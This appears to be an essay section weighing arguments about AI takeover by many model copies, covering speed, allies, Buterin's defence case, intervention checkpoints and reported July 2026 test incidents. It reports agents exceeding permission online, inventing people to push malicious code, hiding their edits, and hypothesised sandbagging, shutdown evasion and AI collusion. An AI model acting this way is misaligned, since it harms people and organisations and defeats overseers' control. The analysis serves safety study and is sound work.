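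Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He points out that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together. But governments defeat many uprisings, often because somebody acted too soon. His comparison works best if all the copies wait for the right moment, and a single copy that acts early for its own purposes could expose the rest.

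In response to the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check, he writes that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to work together, what matters is their total strength compared with ours. That follows, but his reply assumes that AIs from competing developers would take the same side, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming that copies of one model would cooperate.

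### Numbers and intelligence are not power

Writers on superintelligence often assume, as *The Power of Intelligence* notes, that its power would be practically unbounded. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reasoning has a gap, because the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between an AI's capability, meaning what it can do, and its power to affect the world. A capable AI has to gain power before people can lose control of it. People who fear superintelligence are usually pessimistic about preventing AI from gaining that power, so they concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

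Human history supports the distinction. Modern people can change the planet's climate, which people with much the same brains could not do 20,000 years ago. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. Digital minds would start with most of the knowledge, but they would have to take the tools from people or build their own.

Karnofsky notes that his starting population of copies would be more than 1,000 times as large as Google's workforce and more than 100 times as large as the United States armed forces. But soldiers are powerful because they have ships, aircraft and supplies. India and China each have populations several times larger than Karnofsky's, and neither could conquer the world.

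Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft to make a similar point. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down or control it like a simple tool, yet it could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to be in the same position for a long time. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's employees would refuse an order to overthrow a government, while a united population of copies might obey one. But the copies would still lack an army, which Microsoft has not acquired despite its skill and money.

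Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that speed matters much outside a few tasks. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods such as audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and giving each system only the access it needs, rather than having a person approve every action of an AI, which would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without checking them.

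Speed makes some of these methods harder to use. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute, so it would take nine people reading non-stop at 250 words a minute to keep up with it. For a large population, other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones.

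Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. That is a serious gap when applying the essay to takeover, since physical force is the last step of Karnofsky's route. Another weakness is that their best-known argument, that organisations adopt new technology slowly, doesn't apply to attackers. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), which is mainly about people who misuse AI, acknowledges this. When computer worms first spread over the internet, attackers briefly had a large advantage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered through better software and testing, without restricting who could own a computer.

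Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare for another such period by strengthening weakly defended places such as hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that the American government has done little of this. *AI is not normal technology* makes the more basic objection that AI may affect the world gradually and still not be controllable in the way earlier tools were.

### Mexico and Vietnam

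Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger populations. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, on the edge of the Aztec empire of several million people. His men had steel, guns and horses, but in 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed many of them. Cortés came back the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from peoples who hated Aztec rule. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including its ruler. The city fell after a siege of about three months.

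The case supports Karnofsky's emphasis on allies. Many local people wanted the Aztecs to lose, so the Spaniards didn't need to outnumber them. It also suggests that a population of copies would lack allies if few people had a reason to join it. Cortés was also lucky, since he didn't plan the epidemic.

Better technology didn't give the United States control of Vietnam. It had more than half a million troops there by 1968, and it dropped a greater weight of bombs on the region than it had in all of the Second World War. It withdrew in 1973, and North Vietnam took Saigon two years later. American forces could destroy almost any target they found, but that didn't make people obey the South Vietnamese government. But American voters grew tired of the war, and copies would have no voters to answer to. Copies that didn't care how many people they killed would also have options that the American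 government ruled out.

Still, to have control, the copies would need people to obey them until machines took over running the power stations and making the chips that the copies depend on.

### Buterin's case for defence

In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and then kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the story gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He found this inconsistent because the same scenario has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

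He made a rough estimate of how much such measures could slow an epidemic. He guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by 3, and strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut in transmission would reduce that to one or less and the disease would die out. But Buterin's likely range was a tenfold to twentyfold cut, and a tenfold cut would leave each case causing 1.2 to 1.8 more. A designed disease could also be worse than measles. Buterin claimed only that an AI already in a strong position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail in part.

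These defences work only if no single AI controls security forces everywhere, can disable everyone's defences by hacking, or controls information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin thought people could meet the first condition by choosing local and open technology. He expected defenders to win against hacking in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He added that if 100 million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed couldn't produce secure software, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. He proposed that people protect themselves against manipulation by using their own AI that is loyal to them.

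He called his arguments speculative, and said the same of AI 2027.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, replied that nobody in it ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. Another commenter argued that AIs would develop all these defences, and that the best AIs in the scenario are all allied. If a defence threatened their plans, these AIs could fail to develop it or supply a poor version. The 100 million copies might be able to write secure software but choose not to.

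Tom Davidson answered that people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found a good idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He argued that people already disagree about what a responsible AI company should do, so they don't treat a company's failure to do any particular thing as proof of bad intentions, and an AI could benefit from the same uncertainty. Lukas Finnveden thought that pressure from a company united behind building defences would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he expected the company's leaders to trust the AI.

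Both sides agreed that an independent AI with good aims could help, but they disagreed about whether one would be close enough behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind would be too late. Davidson thought six months mattered little when physical construction takes years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Buterin said the answer depends on how AI grows. If every AI's power doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as powerful as the AI behind it, and that ratio stays the same however long the race lasts.

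But growth could itself speed up. Suppose an AI's power is proportional to

1 / (months left before its breakthrough),

and the follower will reach its own breakthrough six months after the leader. When the leader has 24 months left, it is only 30/24, or 1.25, times as powerful as the follower. When it has one month left, it is seven times as powerful. A rival that could have defended people two years earlier might then be useless.

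Several AIs might also unite against people. Finnveden thought misaligned superintelligences would be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one of them might do better by helping people defeat the others in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. Such a deal seems less hopeless with copies no cleverer than people, since people make and enforce agreements with rivals as clever as themselves.

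Buterin's argument therefore depends on having several AIs that are close in strength and don't share the same faults. Having more companies isn't enough if they all train their models with similar methods and data. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. He pointed out that chatbots had already contributed to some users' delusions, and that nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk people out of them.

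### Checkpoints for intervention

Some critics think people would have many chances to stop a takeover. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reply as a formal argument. It says that a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

1. People decide to build it.
2. They give up control of the resources it needs.
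3. They create a fully automated economy.
4. They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

Critics argue that people can prevent the disaster because they can intervene at every checkpoint. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, said that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and others argued in a 2023 article that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips.

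Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the last four checkpoints. A superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds people in almost every field, including planning and persuasion. It could earn its own resources and break into systems without permission. It could also store backups elsewhere in case of a shutdown, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

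Their objection is weaker against the argument from speed and numbers, which doesn't assume minds of that kind. Copies with ordinary human ability could try all of these things, but they would make mistakes, and equally capable people would be looking for those mistakes. The copies would also depend on human suppliers for years if machines still had to replace people in mines, power stations and chip factories. People could therefore have real chances to stop such a population at the later checkpoints, as long as they could keep track of it.

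But the five checkpoints could all fail for the same reason, which is that people don't recognise the threat and so don't intervene. People who miss the threat when they give a system more resources will probably miss it again when they give the system more authority, especially if it has behaved well in the meantime.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. For this to work, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone would have to agree to stop. New abilities are hard to predict, and companies that expect large profits have a reason to play down the danger. No leading developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. With a population of copies, the same decision comes up repeatedly, because somebody has to approve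 each large increase in hardware. The number of chips is also easier to measure than a model's hidden abilities.

### What agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, models from two developers acted without permission against real people and organisations during tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates new models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

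| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares poorly predict how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

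AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most they could do, so the agents didn't escape from a sealed environment. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI couldn't establish how far the agents understood that the people they dealt with were real.

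The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic about three days later, on the morning of the 28th. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. In three days, a copy working continuously at six times human speed would do about 54 eight-hour days of human thinking, and at 50 times human speed it would do 450.

Other incidents took longer to uncover. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of those breaches may therefore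 have gone unnoticed for months.

AISI then began adding tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its newest models. These pauses were short and came after the harm or the attempt, but they show that developers will sometimes stop when they have a clear warning.

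The incidents are good evidence that agents can reach people and systems their operators never meant them to touch, even without being told to deceive or attack. The evidence about warning is mixed. Human caution stopped the worst attempts at AISI, but the institute acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

AISI's tests provide almost no evidence about lasting control. AISI concluded that its agents acted to finish the exercise, and none of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The institute owned the machines and could end any run. Evidence of lasting control would have to come from a case in which people tried to shut down a group of copies and found it still running somewhere else.
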